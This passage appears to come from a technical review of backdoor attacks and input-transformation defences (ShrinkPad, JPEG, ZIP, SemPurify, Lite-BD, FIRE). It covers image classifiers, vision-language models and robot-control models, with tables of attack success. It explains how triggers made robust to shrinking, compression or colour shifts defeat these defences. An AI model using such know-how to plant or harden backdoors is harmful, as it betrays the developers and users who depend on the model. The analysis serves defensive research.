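| BadNets | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Blended patch | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | 86.0 / 96.4 | 86.3 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 97.4 | 90.9 / 98.7 |

ShrinkPad-4 reduced the success rates of all three ordinary attacks to below 5%, but neither operation offered real protection against the prepared versions. For the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, ShrinkPad-2 raised the success rate from 86.0% to 97.2%. This network had mostly seen shrunken and shifted triggers during training, so the defence made the test trigger more like the training triggers.

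Yu and colleagues tested an attack of this type, PhysicalBA. The table shows their results after ShrinkPad, with poisoned accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 57.9 / 2.9 | 41.8 / 3.3 | 71.6 / 1.1 |
| Blended, noise | 36.9 / 0.6 | 31.1 / 3.6 | 50.9 / 10.5 |
| Blended, cartoon | 51.7 / 1.6 | 46.9 / 29.3 | 71.7 / 2.5 |
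| WaNet | 53.5 / 13.2 | 60.0 / 3.0 | 75.4 / 2.2 |
| PhysicalBA | 17.5 / 91.1 | 43.7 / 3.0 | 23.1 / 85.3 |

On Imagenette, ShrinkPad raised PhysicalBA's success rate from 69.1% to 85.3% and lowered poisoned accuracy from 37.6% to 23.1%. Yu and colleagues took many of their settings from BackdoorBox, whose example for this attack shrinks every training trigger by 10% to 20%. If they used that example, the network was never trained on the full-size trigger, and ShrinkPad brought the trigger closer to the sizes used in training.

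### What unchanged clean accuracy can mean

The PhysicalBA networks also kept nearly all their clean accuracy under ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, while the other networks lost much more. Both results are probably due to training on shrunken and shifted images with and without the trigger, which teaches a network to recognise both the object and the trigger after such changes.

A small loss of clean accuracy is not evidence that the defence works. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad lowered the PhysicalBA network's clean accuracy by 3.1 points and left attack success at 91.1%. ShrinkPad-4 lowered the clean accuracy of Li and colleagues' ordinary BadNets networks by 2.7 and 4.3 points, but it reduced attack success to about 1.5%. Training had moved the objects in both attacks, but it had moved the trigger only in PhysicalBA. A buyer can measure clean accuracy on transformed images but cannot tell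 from it whether training also moved the trigger.

The defence's two aims, preserving accuracy on clean images and disabling the trigger, can therefore conflict. ShrinkPad reduces accuracy least when the network has trained on similar changes, but that training may also have made the network respond to the transformed trigger. This could happen when a developer randomly crops images from a poisoned public dataset during training. ShrinkPad achieves both aims when training varied the objects but left the trigger fixed, as in Li and colleagues' ordinary BadNets attack.

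PhysicalBA's failure on GTSRB fits this explanation. After ShrinkPad, accuracy was 43.7% on poisoned images and 43.9% on clean ones, so the trigger no longer had a noticeable effect, but the network also misclassified most clean signs. Yu and colleagues don't explain why PhysicalBA's training had a different effect on this dataset.

### Real objects and JPEG compression

JPEG compression had little effect on two recent attacks with physical triggers. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marked traffic signs with fluorescent ink that becomes visible under ultraviolet light. It attacked two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A successful attack made the system misread the sign, for example as a stop sign.

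In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked robot-control models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug, in the robot's view.

The two studies applied compression at different stages. The table gives attack success in percent.

| System | Where JPEG was applied | Without JPEG | With JPEG |
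|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, detector | Training images | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv11, detector | Training images | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, vision-language model | Training images | 100 | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4, vision-language model | Training images | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA, robot control | Test images, quality 20 | 95.3 | 87.5 |

Yuan and colleagues tested each system on 104 photographs, so the change for YOLOv11 is one photograph. They argue that compression fails because the ink mark does not depend on tiny changes to pixels. The systems were trained on compressed images, so they could learn what the mark looks like after compression. The experiment shows that a developer could not have prevented this backdoor by compressing the training data. It doesn't measure how well compression protects a buyer whose model learned the mark from uncompressed images.

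The robot experiment is closer to the buyer's situation, because Zhou and colleagues compressed only the images given to the finished model. Attack success declined slowly, to 93.3% at JPEG quality 80, 89.4% at quality 40 and 87.5% at quality 20. In the same simulated tasks without the mug, the robot's success rate fell from 95.0% to 90.8%.

Attack success has a different meaning here, because the attacker wants the robot to fail at its task. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as:

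attack success = (1 − M / M₀) × (N / N₀)

M and N are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the mug, and M₀ and N₀ are the same rates for a model without a backdoor. The measure therefore also falls when compression makes the robot worse at tasks without the mug. If compression doesn't change M₀ and N₀, the robot completed about 3% of tasks with the mug in view before compression and about 7% at quality 20. On that assumption, about half of the measured decline comes from poorer performance without the mug.

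Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the mug by its robust features rather than by fine detail. JPEG is designed to preserve such features, and the robot needs them to find the cups, bottles and boxes it handles. Compression strong enough to hide the mug would probably hide those objects too. Flipping the image would cause another problem for a robot because it reverses left and right.

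### A colour shift as the trigger

A trigger can also be a property of the whole picture. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount t. Flipping an image only rearranges its pixels, while resizing and blurring replace them with weighted averages whose weights add up to 1. For any of these operations T:

T(x + t) = T(x) + t

The equation is exact for a shift in red, green and blue values, as long as the shift doesn't push any pixel past black or full brightness. The transformed image then has the same colour shift. ShrinkPad adds a border without the shift, but the image inside the border keeps it.

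JPEG compression preserves a uniform brightness shift with little change. Raising the brightness of an 8×8 block by t levels changes only the coefficient for the block's average, by 8t. At quality 50, JPEG usually rounds this coefficient to the nearest multiple of 16, which changes the block's average brightness by at most one level.

Jiang and colleagues report that their attack withstood preprocessing defences better than earlier attacks. A defender could counter it by adjusting every image to the same average colour, but colour also helps to identify objects. In Li and colleagues' tests of ordinary backdoors, the strongest random hue changes lowered clean accuracy by about six to seven percentage points.

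### Stronger and less predictable transformations

A defender can shrink the image further than the attacker expected. When Li and colleagues trained with shrinks of up to four pixels, attack success stayed high for every shrink in that range and dropped sharply beyond it. However, the clean training images covered the same range, so the network wasn't trained to recognise ordinary objects at larger shrinks either.

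The attacker can respond by training on a wider range of shrink sizes. When the maximum was above four pixels, BadNets and the Blended patch still succeeded almost every time against ShrinkPad-4. The label-consistent attack became weaker as the range grew. It had far fewer poisoned images, and Li and colleagues explain that a more varied trigger needs more examples. The outcome therefore depends on how many images the attacker can poison and how much clean accuracy the defender can give up.

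Keeping the settings secret or choosing them at random gives limited protection, because an attacker can train on a range of settings. Li and colleagues did so because they assumed that the attacker doesn't know the exact settings. If training covered shrinks of one to four pixels and the defender picks a shrink of one to eight pixels at random, about half of the attacks should still succeed. Always shrinking by eight pixels would stop more attacks, but the model would misclassify more clean images.

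Using an operation the attacker did not expect may work better than using an expected operation at an unexpected setting. According to Jiang and colleagues, attacks trained on transformed triggers fail against operations that the training left out. Yu and colleagues' results support this for PhysicalBA, an attack that prepares the network for changes in size, position and angle. ZIP, which blurs and then restores images, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 7.7% on Imagenette, with poisoned accuracy of 86% to 87%. Yu and colleagues' own defence, SemPurify, reduced the success rate to 0.1% and 7.3%.

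Those tests used only small patches, and ZIP failed completely against Miah and Bi's 6×6 patch on CIFAR-10. ZIP and SemPurify are also far slower than ShrinkPad. SemPurify, the faster of the two, took about half a second per Imagenette image.

### Combining operations that stop different triggers

Combining two kinds of operation works against more triggers than strengthening either one. Miah and Bi measured the two stages of Lite-BD separately and together on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The table gives attack success in percent.

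| Attack | Shrink and restore | Remove frequencies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 6×6 patch | 4.0 | 98.2 | 1.7 |
| WaNet | 6.6 | 98.2 | 4.3 |
| Low-frequency trigger | 94.4 | 21.1 | 11.1 |

Shrinking stopped the patch and warp triggers but not the smooth trigger, while removing frequencies stopped only the smooth trigger. Combining the two defences requires extra queries to the classifier and causes additional mistakes on clean images. The defender also has to choose how far to shrink the image. Miah and Bi found that shrinking more lowered both attack success and poisoned accuracy, and they recommend an intermediate setting.

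Ahlers and colleagues use transformations differently in their defence, FIRE. It compares the network's internal response to a triggered image with its response to a transformed copy. FIRE averages the difference over several images to estimate the trigger's effect, then subtracts this estimate from the response to later images. When they used ShrinkPad to make the copies, poisoned accuracy on the first image matched that of ShrinkPad alone and improved with further images for six of the seven attacks.

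FIRE needs access to the network's internal values and a separate detector to flag triggered images. It also works less well on networks trained on transformed triggers, because a triggered image and its transformed copy may produce nearly the same response. Ahlers and colleagues therefore offer a version that compares triggered images with a small set of clean ones instead.

None of these tests used an object such as the blue mug as a trigger. Fine-tuning the model on clean data is unlikely to help, because Zhou and colleagues measured the 95.3% success rate after doing this. SemPurify would probably restore the mug along with everything else, because it uses a description of the objects in a picture to guide its restoration.
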